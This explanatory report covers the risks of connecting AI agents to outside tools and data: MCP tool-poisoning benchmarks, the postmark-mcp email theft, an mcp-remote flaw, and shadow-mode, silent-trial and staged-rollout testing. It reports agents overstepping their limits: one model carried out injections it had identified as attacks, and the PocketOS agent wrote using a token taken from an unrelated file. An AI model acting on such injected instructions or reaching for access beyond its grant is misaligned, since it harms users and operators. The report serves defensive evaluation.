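A user may not notice when an attack succeeds. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, records both whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. When both happen, the user has no reason to complain, so an operator who relies on complaints to detect attacks would miss it.

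### How often attacks on MCP tools succeed

In early tests, malicious tool descriptions often worked. *MCPTox* (2025) used tools from more than 45 real MCP servers and found that attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 61.8% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tested four older OpenAI models, and malicious descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs.

More recently, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether stolen data actually reached the attacker. The researchers gave 18 models an ordinary task and two MCP servers, one malicious and one with five legitimate tools for handling files and web requests. They planted a made-up secret in a file and set up a separate server to act as the attacker and record any contact. They ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 frameworks, the software that connects a model to its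 tools. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 trials that produced a result.

"Success" covers three outcomes. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 trials, or 2.8% of all trials. In another 487, the agent contacted the server but didn't send the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent took a step the attacker wanted, such as reading a forbidden file, but didn't contact the server. Most of those steps were calls to the attacker's tools, which were harmless stand-ins and couldn't send anything, so the 2.8% probably understates how often real tools would have leaked data.

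| Model | Trials | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor. Operators therefore can't assume that upgrading a model makes it safer. They also can't rely on an agent to resist an attack it has flagged. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out.

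The choice of framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time on nine of the twelve. The rate for Pydantic AI was 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing it for security. They found no framework that deliberately checks tool descriptions for attacks.

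These rates apply only after the operator has connected a hostile tool, so they don't give the chance that a new tool will cause harm. If 1 in 1,000 available tools were hostile, a 22.9% success rate would mean a successful attack from about 1 in 4,400. The scenarios also came from published techniques and were the same for every model. A model with a low rate may have seen similar attacks in training, and may do worse against a real attacker who tries something new.

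### The latest models and planted content

The most recent figures on planted content come mainly from AI companies' own reports. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks, those made through planted content, on the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. When the user attacked GPT-5.6 Sol directly, only about 0.05% of attempts worked. OpenAI has evidently made much more progress on hostile users than on hostile documents. According to its October figure, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

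Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still in some tests. The Decoder reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The browser result is encouraging but doesn't prove immunity, because if the true success rate were 2%, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successes about 7% of the time.

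An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figure for 100 attempts would be 99%. The actual figure is probably lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An agent that resists most attacks may still have a few weak points where repeated attempts succeed, and a new tool can add one.

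OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long business tasks is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its result illustrates how a model can pass every older test and still fail a new one.

### postmark-mcp: an update that copied every email

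In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer had taken code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public software registry. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm, The Stack reported.

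The agents had no sign of the theft because the email tool sent their emails as requested. The model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference, because the attack was in the tool's code and not in anything the model read.

Koi describes a trusted tool that suddenly became malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had a good record for two days, and the developer may well have planned the theft from the beginning.

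The scale of the theft is also uncertain. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi also sells software for detecting malicious packages.

After Koi contacted the developer, he removed the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but existing copies kept sending emails to him until users uninstalled them.

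### CVE-2025-6514: a flaw in the connection itself

In July 2025, the software company JFrog (2025) disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-6514, severity 9.6 out of 10) in mcp-remote, a program that lets applications built for local tools connect to remote MCP servers. If a user connected to a malicious server through versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, the server could run commands on the user's computer and take full control of it. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

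MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none" when it was published, so the case is a demonstrated weakness rather than a known attack.

Connecting to the server was enough for the attack to work, even if the agent never called a tool. An operator who connected an unfamiliar server just to see what it offered could have lost control of the computer before reading the list of tools. It is safer to make the first connection from an isolated machine that holds no real credentials or customer data.

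### Why this hazard need not fade

In the earlier example, an integration with 100 clean tasks had only a 1 in 1,400 chance of being bad, because bad integrations failed at random on 5% of tasks. A hostile developer can instead choose when to attack, releasing honest versions for as long as they like. They have a reason to wait, because an established tool has more users to steal from.

Suppose each outside tool has a constant chance $c$ per month of becoming hostile. The chance that at least one of $n$ tools does so within a year is

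$$1-(1-c)^{12n}$$

With 20 tools and a chance of 1 in 1,000 per tool each month, that comes to 21% over a year. The monthly figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. But if the chance doesn't depend on a tool's age, the risk is part of the lasting rise in failures.

Planted content can also become more dangerous over time. The courier's notes field might go a year without a malicious entry because nobody would gain anything by fooling the agent. Once the agent can pay refunds, people have a reason to try. The new tool has made an old data source riskier, so the year without malicious entries can't be used to predict what will follow.

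A more resistant model can reduce the danger, as the differences among Anthropic's models show, but only if the operator switches to it.

### Pinned versions

An operator can pin a tool to one version so that it doesn't update automatically. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, confirms that postmark-mcp turned malicious in version 1.0.16. Operators who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe, but any who first installed the package a few days after that release and pinned the newest version would have kept running the malicious code.

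Pinning mcp-remote would have prolonged the risk, because an organization that stayed on version 0.1.15 would have kept the flaw after a fix was available.

A sensible compromise is to install security fixes at once and wait two weeks before accepting other updates. The public record about postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the malicious version, so a two-week wait would have been long enough. But waiting only helps if somebody else finds the problem first, and an attacker could label a malicious update as a security fix.

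Pinning also works only for software the operator runs. The owner of a remote server can change it at any time, and *ProbeID* found that the version number may not reflect the change.

### Renewed approval after a change

Another precaution is to make someone approve a tool again whenever it changes. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and argument format. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code. Software could compare hashes at the start of each session and block a changed tool until someone has reviewed it. None of the 12 frameworks they examined does this, and they didn't test how many attacks it would stop.

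It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the new line was in the code and, according to Koi, nothing else had changed. A hash of the whole package would have revealed the change, but a reviewer would still have had to spot one bad line. Because tools change so often, most alerts would also be for harmless edits, and staff who approve dozens of these may stop reading them closely.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions in tool descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned a related tool, as good descriptions often do. The scanner could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but an operator who relied on it alone would miss more than half of these attacks.

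Operators probably can't rely on their suppliers to do this checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that protection against changed tools should come from "host-side review of tool calls", meaning review by the program that runs the agent. LangChain, which makes one of the most popular frameworks for building such programs, replied that its library should pass on tool information exactly as it receives it. Microsoft said that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is reasonable for one component, but together they leave the checking to the operator.

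### Keeping private data away from untrusted text

The best experimental evidence is for controls on what an agent may do with untrusted text. When Wang and colleagues tested defences on their simulated incidents, five current models caused no harm if either software tracked where data came from and where it went, or the user had to confirm risky actions. Checks that only looked for suspicious wording in an action were weaker, because rephrased attacks still caused some harm.

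Human confirmation may work less well outside a simulation. A staff member who reviews 200 refunds a week will sometimes approve one without checking it, and a planted note may make a bad refund look routine.

Reco's test suggests that the separation should be in software, not just in the agent's instructions, since the agent in that test had clear orders to ignore instructions in customer records. The shop could use two agents. One would read the courier's notes and could report only a status from a fixed list, such as "delivered", "delayed" or "lost". The other would have the refund tool and the customer records, and would see the status but never the notes. A fake approval in a note could not then reach the agent that can issue refunds.

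The shop would lose some useful details, such as which neighbour took the parcel in. A dishonest note might still persuade the first agent to report a parcel as lost, so the shop would also need a limit on refunds.

Separation would not have prevented the postmark-mcp theft, because an email tool needs access to the emails it sends. The shop could instead compare the recipients in its email provider's logs with those the agent requested, a kind of check Knight Capital did not have for its orders. This would reveal an extra address on every message.

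## Shadow-mode testing: how it works and what trials have found

Before a shop lets its agent pay refunds, it can run the agent in shadow mode, which records each refund the agent requests instead of paying it. These records are good evidence of the first refund the agent would request, but weaker evidence of what it would do next, because the first refund was never paid.

### The procedure for an agent

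A shadow trial of the refund tool has six steps:

1. The shop sends each customer's message to its staff as usual, and a copy to the shadow agent.
2. The agent reads whatever it needs from the shop's real records.
3. When the agent requests a refund, the program that runs its tools intercepts the request.
4. The program returns a simulated result so that the agent can continue.
5. The program records the request and everything the agent had read by then.
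6. The shop compares the request with what its staff did.

To intercept writes, the shop needs a complete list of them. A list of tool names isn't enough if one tool can both read and write. An agent may also find a way to write that isn't on the list, as the PocketOS agent did with a token from an unrelated file. It's safer to give the shadow agent credentials that can't change anything. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that diagnose problems in recommendation systems with read-only access to production data. They make any code changes in an isolated copy of the repository.

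Staff should decide each case without seeing the agent's draft. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of surveyed teams rely on people to check their agents' work, and in some teams an expert approves each action the agent suggests. That protects customers but is a weaker test, because an expert who sees a plausible amount may approve it without working out the right one.

Timing can also make the comparison show a mismatch when nobody made a mistake. If staff pay the refund before the shadow agent looks up the order, the agent will see that the customer already has the money and correctly do nothing.

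Even a real mismatch isn't always the agent's error. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) compared a small new model with an existing system that chose which carers to contact about home-care work. The two disagreed in 77 of 880 recorded cases. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which system had made which decision, preferred the new model's choice in 48 of those.

The scheduler also reviewed a sample of cases where the two agreed. This review showed that the new model approved 27.3% of the carers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the existing system. Comparing the new model only with the existing system's decisions had not shown this weakness. The shop should therefore have someone review a sample of the refunds on which its staff and its agent agree.

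### After the first suppressed write

Suppose a customer buys a $12 mug and a $30 teapot in one order, and the mug arrives broken. A live agent and a shadow agent might proceed as follows:

| Step | Live agent | Shadow agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order: $42 paid, nothing refunded | Sees the same |
| 2 | Requests a $12 refund | Makes the same request, which the program intercepts |
| 3 | Gets a receipt | Gets a simulated receipt |
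| 4 | Checks the order: $12 refunded | Checks the order: nothing refunded |
| 5 | Tells the customer the money is on its way | Requests the $12 refund again |

The shadow record now contains $24 of refunds for a $12 mug. The live agent stopped after one payment because it could see the refund in the ledger, but a reviewer reading the shadow record might conclude that the agent pays customers twice.

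In the notation used earlier, the model chooses each action from its tool definitions and its history so far, $a_t = \pi(D, H_t)$. If the first write comes at step $k$, the live and shadow agents have had the same history up to that point, so the shadow agent's choice of $a_k$ is a fair sample of what the live agent would do. From step $k+1$ the histories differ:

$$H^{\text{shadow}}_{k+1} \neq H^{\text{live}}_{k+1}$$

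The later actions are then responses to a situation that the live agent would not have faced.

A suppressed write can also hide faults. A real refund to a closed account might fail with an error that the agent misreads, but a simulated receipt always reports success. If the program returns an error instead, the agent may try other routes it would not have needed in live use. The number of attempts is then a poor guide to how many would have succeeded, as in the transfer-tool study.

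*Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends hard limits on how often an agent may retry a tool. A limit would stop the shadow agent from requesting the same refund indefinitely, but the record would still be unreliable from the second request on.

Messages to the customer cause the same problem. If the shadow agent asks for a photo of the broken mug and the staff member doesn't, no photo arrives. tianpan.co's *The shadow deploy that proved nothing* (2026) argues that running a new version in parallel misses how it would change what users do next. If an agent messages customers often, the record may be reliable only up to its first reply.

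Shadow mode is therefore weakest on tasks that need several writes. If an agent sends a replacement for a broken mug and then wrongly refunds it too, the mistake comes at the second write, when the trial is no longer realistic.

### Testing beyond the first write

The easiest remedy is to score only the steps up to and including the agent's first write or message. For a refund tool, this would still catch errors in the first request, such as asking for 12 cents instead of 1,200, omitting the amount or labeling the refund "fraudulent" without justification. But the shop would not learn how the agent reads receipts or handles a second refund on the same order.

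The shop can extend the test by restarting the agent after each real message and giving it the actual conversation so far. This covers more decisions, but staff handled the conversation leading up to each one, so an early mistake by the agent can't cause later ones.

A better simulated tool is another option. It could remember each refund it pretended to make, and the order lookup could subtract those refunds from the real balance:

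$$\text{balance shown} = \text{real balance} - \text{simulated refunds}$$

The agent in the example would then see $30 left on the order and stop. But every other tool that could reveal a refund, such as the customer's email history, would need the same adjustment.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a related technique for testing a change to a tool's responses, in which developers intercept the agent's requests and return responses as if the change were already live. Microsoft says this shortens each test from days to minutes because nobody has to deploy a new version of the tool first.

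A simulated tool is limited by its builder's assumptions. If the programmer wrongly believes that the payment company expects dollars, the simulated tool will accept 12 as a correct refund for the mug, and the test will pass. The Ariane 5 project took a similar risk when it replaced real guidance units with software models in tests.

A sandbox avoids this by running the real tool on a copy of the data. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* distinguishes "staged" mode, which shows what an automated workflow would do, from "shadow evaluation," which runs the real write operation on a safe target outside production. The shop could load a copy of its orders into a test database and connect the payment company's test system. A refund would then change the copied ledger, and the agent's next lookup would show the right balance.

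The quality of the copy depends on what the shop is copying. A code repository is easy to duplicate exactly, but a copy of the shop's records goes out of date as soon as the next order arrives. No copy includes the customer, and a test payment system may not reproduce every delay or refusal of the real one.

tianpan.co suggests having a language model play the customer for the next few turns. The difficulty is getting it to behave like one. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how agents get information from people, found that a model given only notes and a set of rules answered unlike real people. The researchers recorded people in the same role and used those records to build a more realistic simulator. Small differences can matter. If a person rejects a plan and mentions the missing fact, the agent can repair the plan without asking a question. A simulated customer who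 explains every complaint fully could make the shop's agent look better than it is.

### A satellite that forecasters watched for 16 months

Weather forecasters have compared data from new instruments with their own forecasts since at least the 1980s. Aeolus, the first satellite to measure winds with a laser, is a well-documented case. The European Space Agency launched it on 22 August 2018. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) received its data from September 2018 but kept them out of its operational forecasts until 9 January 2020.

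Rennie and Isaksen (2024), in *The NWP impact of Aeolus Level-2B winds at ECMWF*, describe how the monitoring worked. For each wind that the satellite observed, $O$, they took the wind that a short-range forecast gave for the same place and time, $B$, and calculated the difference:

$$d = O - B$$

If the forecasts are right on average, the average of $d$ is the satellite's systematic error. The forecasts were a good reference, since their average difference from weather-balloon measurements is typically less than 0.3 metres per second. If the two sources' random errors are independent, their variances add:

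$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_O^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

In September 2018, $\sigma_d$ for winds in clear air was about 4.4 metres per second. Rennie and Isaksen estimated the forecast's share, $\sigma_B$, at about 1.6, which leaves about 4.1 for the satellite, so most of the disagreement came from the new instrument.

The comparison exposed several faults before the data could affect a forecast, and others appeared after activation:

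| Fault | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty "hot" pixels in the detector | Wrong winds at particular heights | Found in the first months; regular correction from June 2019 |
| Bug in the satellite's on-board software | Errors of up to about 1 m/s that varied along the orbit | Noticed in early 2019; corrected in 2020 |
| Calibration files for the wrong laser | Very large errors | 28 June to 2 August 2019 |
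| Uneven temperature across the telescope's mirror | Errors of several m/s that varied with place and season | Explained in autumn 2019; full correction from April 2020 |
| Jump in the instrument's internal reference | Sudden change in average error | About 22 January 2020, two weeks after activation |
| Further large steps in the same reference | Larger errors until engineers changed the software | December 2020 |
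| Pixel damaged by cosmic rays | One height range unusable | December 2022 |

The mirror fault was especially hard to find. According to ECMWF, a change of only 0.1°C in the temperature difference across the mirror shifted the measured wind by about 5 metres per second. Engineers had expected some temperature effect, but a much smaller and simpler one. The researchers found the cause by comparing the wind errors with the satellite's own temperature readings.

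A two-week trial in September 2018 would have been misleading because the clear-air winds were then close to correct on average. By early January 2019 they were off by about 2 metres per second, even excluding the heights affected by hot pixels.

Monitoring showed whether the winds were accurate, but not whether using them would improve forecasts, so ECMWF separately ran forecasts with and without the Aeolus data. Rennie and Isaksen, in *Use of Aeolus observations at ECMWF*, say these experiments took 12 months and several rounds of refinement. In the tropics and the southern hemisphere, the Aeolus data brought short-range forecasts up to 1.5% closer to other wind measurements.

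These experiments used a sandbox copy of the whole forecasting system, which avoided the problem of the suppressed refund. Each forecast started from the results of the previous one, so the effects of the new data carried forward as they would in real use.

ECMWF started using the data before every repair was finished. At first it applied a rough correction for the mirror fault, recalculated once a week from the previous week's errors, so a sudden jump like the one in late January could go partly uncorrected for several days. Britain's Met Office was more cautious, and ESA reports that it initially used only the winds measured from clouds and airborne particles, which the mirror fault barely affected.

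ECMWF described 16 months as unusually fast for a completely new type of satellite data. Few companies would wait that long to use a courier's feed of parcel statuses, which is much simpler than data from a laser in orbit. Companies could more easily copy ECMWF's practice of comparing the winds with its forecasts even after it began to use them, which is how it noticed the later faults.

### Silent trials in hospitals

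Hospitals call the same method a silent trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that needs surgery. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients at a children's hospital in Toronto and recorded its predictions without showing them to the doctors.

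The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The model had scored 0.90 on the original data, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50 and classified every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger on average than the earlier ones, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for both raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to about 0.85.

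The data source failed silently, since the images would have looked normal to doctors and the model returned a prediction for each one without raising an error. Tests on the original data could not have revealed the problem, because the images in that data were already in the right format.

The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. At the threshold they had chosen, one version caught 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of the 636 others, so about four in five of its warnings would have been false. A silent trial lets doctors decide whether they could work with that many false alarms before any child has an unnecessary test.

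The doctors didn't see the predictions, so the trial could not show how they would respond, for example whether they would come to ignore the warnings or trust them too much. A shadow trial of the Boeing 737 MAX's nose-down function would likewise not have shown how pilots would respond to it.

Many silent trials also don't check whether the predictions were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic. There were no formal guidelines for running these trials. One of the researchers would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

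### Driver-assistance software

Tesla has used shadow mode on a far larger scale. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) reported the company was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars, including while Autopilot was off. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said features in shadow mode run in the background without moving the car's controls, and that it compares them with how people drive.

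Shadow mode suits a feature that acts once, such as emergency braking. If the software would have braked hard on an empty road and the driver carried on safely, the record shows a clear false alarm. With hundreds of thousands of cars, Tesla can collect many examples of situations a small test fleet would rarely encounter.

Shadow mode is less suited to testing continuous steering. Suppose the software would have moved slightly left and the driver didn't. A second later, the cameras show the road from the driver's position, so the test can't show what would have followed from the software's choice. If the software were steering, the car could drift a little further with each decision, but the shadow record would show only a series of small disagreements that look harmless.

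Public accounts of Tesla's shadow mode mostly describe how much data it collects. They give much less detail on which faults it found or missed, so they don't provide a success rate that agent operators could use.

### Results for agents

For agents that act through tools, most of the public material from 2025 and 2026 is advice. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends shadow tests as the last of four testing layers, to catch problems that a test environment can't reproduce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places shadow mode after simulator tests and before a limited release. The advice is sensible, but AWS doesn't report how many faults shadow tests catch or how well they predict live failures.

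Wu (2026) built an automatic observer for a working agent system and reports detailed measurements in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. The observer reads the system's output and looks for false content that began as an internal error, such as a news analysis that the system had written from an error page. Because the observer only reads, it is easier to test in shadow mode than a tool that issues refunds.

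On its first run in shadow mode, the observer wrongly flagged star ratings as suspicious repetition. About ten sources used the same rating format, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed it the same day, and the observer then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

Wu set the passing criteria in advance. The observer had to have no unfixed recurring false alarm, cost almost nothing on days without problems, and have either one confirmed detection or a period with no alarms. A broken observer that never flagged anything would meet all three criteria, so Wu also ran separate tests. The observer caught all six known examples of bad output but missed all four examples of new kinds.

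Before switching the observer to live mode, Wu checked the switch and found that it wasn't connected, so turning it on would have left the observer in shadow mode indefinitely. During the same check, Wu found that automatic tests had been adding fake failures to the observer's records for about two months.

One fault appeared only after activation. In live mode, the observer's findings were supposed to lower the system's quality scores, but the software added them after it had prepared the request for those scores. The findings could not affect scoring, but they appeared in reports as if they had. Wu found the fault on the first live day by auditing the code. Shadow mode could not have exposed it, because shadow mode disconnects findings from their effects. A refund tool could have the same kind of fault in the step that sends the money.

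The observer flagged nothing in its 12 recorded live days either, so Wu reports its live accuracy as undefined. The study is good evidence that a shadow trial can catch a recurring false alarm with little effort, but it can't show how well 26 quiet days predict the observer's accuracy on real problems. It also covers only one system, which Wu built and evaluated with an AI assistant.

### Why data feeds suit shadow mode better

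A data feed's answers usually don't depend on what the agent does with them. The courier reports the same status for a parcel whether or not the shop's agent reads it, so the shop can log the feed for months without affecting the answers. Each entry is a separate test of the feed, and later events often show whether the entry was true.

The shop could begin by recording every status from the courier feed without showing any to the agent. If the courier marks parcels as delivered when they reach the depot, some customers will write to ask where their parcels are after they have been marked as delivered. Staff can compare these messages with the recorded statuses. They should also contact a random sample of other customers, since many people whose parcel is a day late never complain.

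If the agent changes, the shop can reuse the log by replaying the same statuses to an agent with a new model or new instructions, then comparing the agent's answers with what is now known about each parcel. A log of refund requests is much less reusable, because a different agent may make a different first request and need results that the log doesn't contain.

An accurate feed can still mislead the agent, so the shop also needs a second stage like ECMWF's experimental forecasts. A copy of the agent would read the feed and draft decisions while staff decide the real cases without it. If the agent refuses refunds because it takes "delivered" to mean "delivered undamaged", the drafts will show this even though every status was correct.

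Even in shadow mode, reading a feed can do damage, as it did with the CrowdStrike update, so the first trial should run in a separate process. A trial also can't show whether people will plant false delivery notes once refunds depend on them.

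## Staged rollout: how much exposure is enough, and what the record shows

A shadow trial stops being realistic at the agent's first write, because no money moves. In a staged rollout the agent issues real refunds, and the shop limits the damage by restricting how many it can issue or which ones. Any fault a stage reveals harms real customers, so the shop has to decide how small to make each stage and how long to wait before widening it.

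### Staging by traffic and by permission

Staging by traffic means making the new tool available in, say, 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them. Staging by permission means letting the agent only read at first, then take actions that staff can undo, and finally take actions they can't.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation for business agents, has five permission levels. The agent starts in a sandbox and moves on to retrieving information, preparing actions for a person to approve, carrying out limited actions itself and finally running whole approved workflows. It recommends that most businesses begin with agents that retrieve information or prepare actions. The shop could introduce its refund tool in a similar way:

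| Stage | What the agent can do | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Check whether an order qualifies for a refund | No money moves |
| Draft | Fill in a refund for staff to approve | Staff can reject it |
| Delayed payment | Issue refunds that wait 24 hours | Staff can cancel it |
| Small payments | Pay up to $20 at once | The shop probably loses up to $20 |
| Full use | Pay up to the price of the order | The shop probably loses the money |

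*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the technique in the third row "write staging". The agent's action stays pending until someone confirms it, which makes an otherwise irreversible step reversible.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example for scientific computing. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers added these details after trying out the system.

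It isn't always obvious which actions staff can undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. The shop can cancel a pending refund, but it can't recall the email telling the customer that the money is on its way once it's sent, so it should delay that email too.

The shop can limit traffic to reduce the number of failures, or limit permissions to reduce the damage each one can do. Traffic staging also gives the shop a comparison group if it chooses the conversations at random. But permission staging tests only the actions allowed at each stage, so a month of correct lookups is no evidence that the agent will enter refund amounts correctly.

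### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose the tool fails in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tasks without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, because a failure that common would have had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and 1% of them use the new tool, reaching 3,000 tasks with the tool takes 30 days.

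A staged rollout would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update almost at once, because a failure that happens every time is much easier to find than an intermittent one.

Those 3,000 tasks will contain three failures on average, whatever share of traffic they come from. A small share mainly helps when failures take time to come to light. The table assumes a 1-in-1,000 failure that customers report after a week:

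| Share of 10,000 daily tasks | Time to reach 3,000 tasks | Average failures in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 7 hours | 70 |
| 10% | 3 days | 7 |
| 1% | 30 days | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 300 days | 0.07 |

The shop is much smaller, with 200 refund conversations a week. At 1% of those, it would need almost 29 years to reach 3,000, and even at full traffic it would need 15 weeks. A small operator therefore gains little from testing on a tiny share of its traffic and should rely more on limited permissions.

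If one failure occurs in 3,000 tasks, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and two failures raise it to 2.1 in 1,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 with one failure, an operator would need about 4,700 tasks. After a repair, the count should start again, because the earlier tasks tested a different version. The repaired fault should stay on the record, since an operator who removes each fault after fixing it will always seem to have had none.

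The 3/n rule doesn't help with tasks that already fail sometimes. To find out whether the refund tool interferes with other conversations, the shop must compare conversations with and without it. Suppose 2% of these conversations fail without the tool, and the tool adds 4.7 percentage points, as the distractor did for Qwen3.5-9B. A standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with about 300 conversations in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point, it would need about 14,000 in each.

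### Why a clean stage can mislead

Tasks are rarely independent. If several refunds go to the same customer, they probably involve similar orders, and a fault that spares one will tend to spare the rest. With $m$ tasks per customer and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the number of independent tasks is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 3,000 refunds come from 100 business customers with 30 each, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5. These refunds provide about as much information as 194 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5% instead of 0.1%. A rollout only to customers who pay in dollars would never reveal the agent's mistake with yen. The shop should choose customers at random from every country it serves and add test orders for the unusual cases.

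If staff eventually discover only a fraction $d$ of failures, the limit becomes $3/(dn)$. For a shop that notices half its wrong refunds, 3,000 apparently clean tasks rule out only rates above 2 in 1,000. Delay has a similar effect. If customers take a month to notice that a refund was 12 cents instead of $12, the shop can learn almost nothing about that mistake from a clean record at the end of a 30-day stage, and would have to wait another month before widening the rollout.

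A stage long enough to reveal common failures may be far too short to reveal rare, expensive ones. A 1-in-100,000 failure has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tasks. If that failure costs $50,000, it adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each task, whereas losing $12 once in 1,000 tasks adds about 1 cent. A 95% chance of seeing the rare failure would take 300,000 tasks, or more than eight years at 100 a day. A cap on the total refunded each day is a better safeguard, because it works even if the shop never learns what could go wrong.

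The arithmetic also holds only if later tasks resemble earlier ones, and attackers can make them differ. A thief has little reason to plant a false delivery note while the agent can pay only 1% of customers, and no more than $20 each. The shop can't learn much about such attacks by waiting for them, so it has to simulate them.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic did this before and during a year-long rollout of a browser extension that lets its Claude models read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The browser is both a data source full of text written by strangers and a tool that can act on almost any website.

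Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the first stage of the rollout in August 2025, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Users could choose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked permission before taking high-risk actions such as buying or publishing something. Anthropic blocked it from financial sites and some other categories of site, and looked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive.

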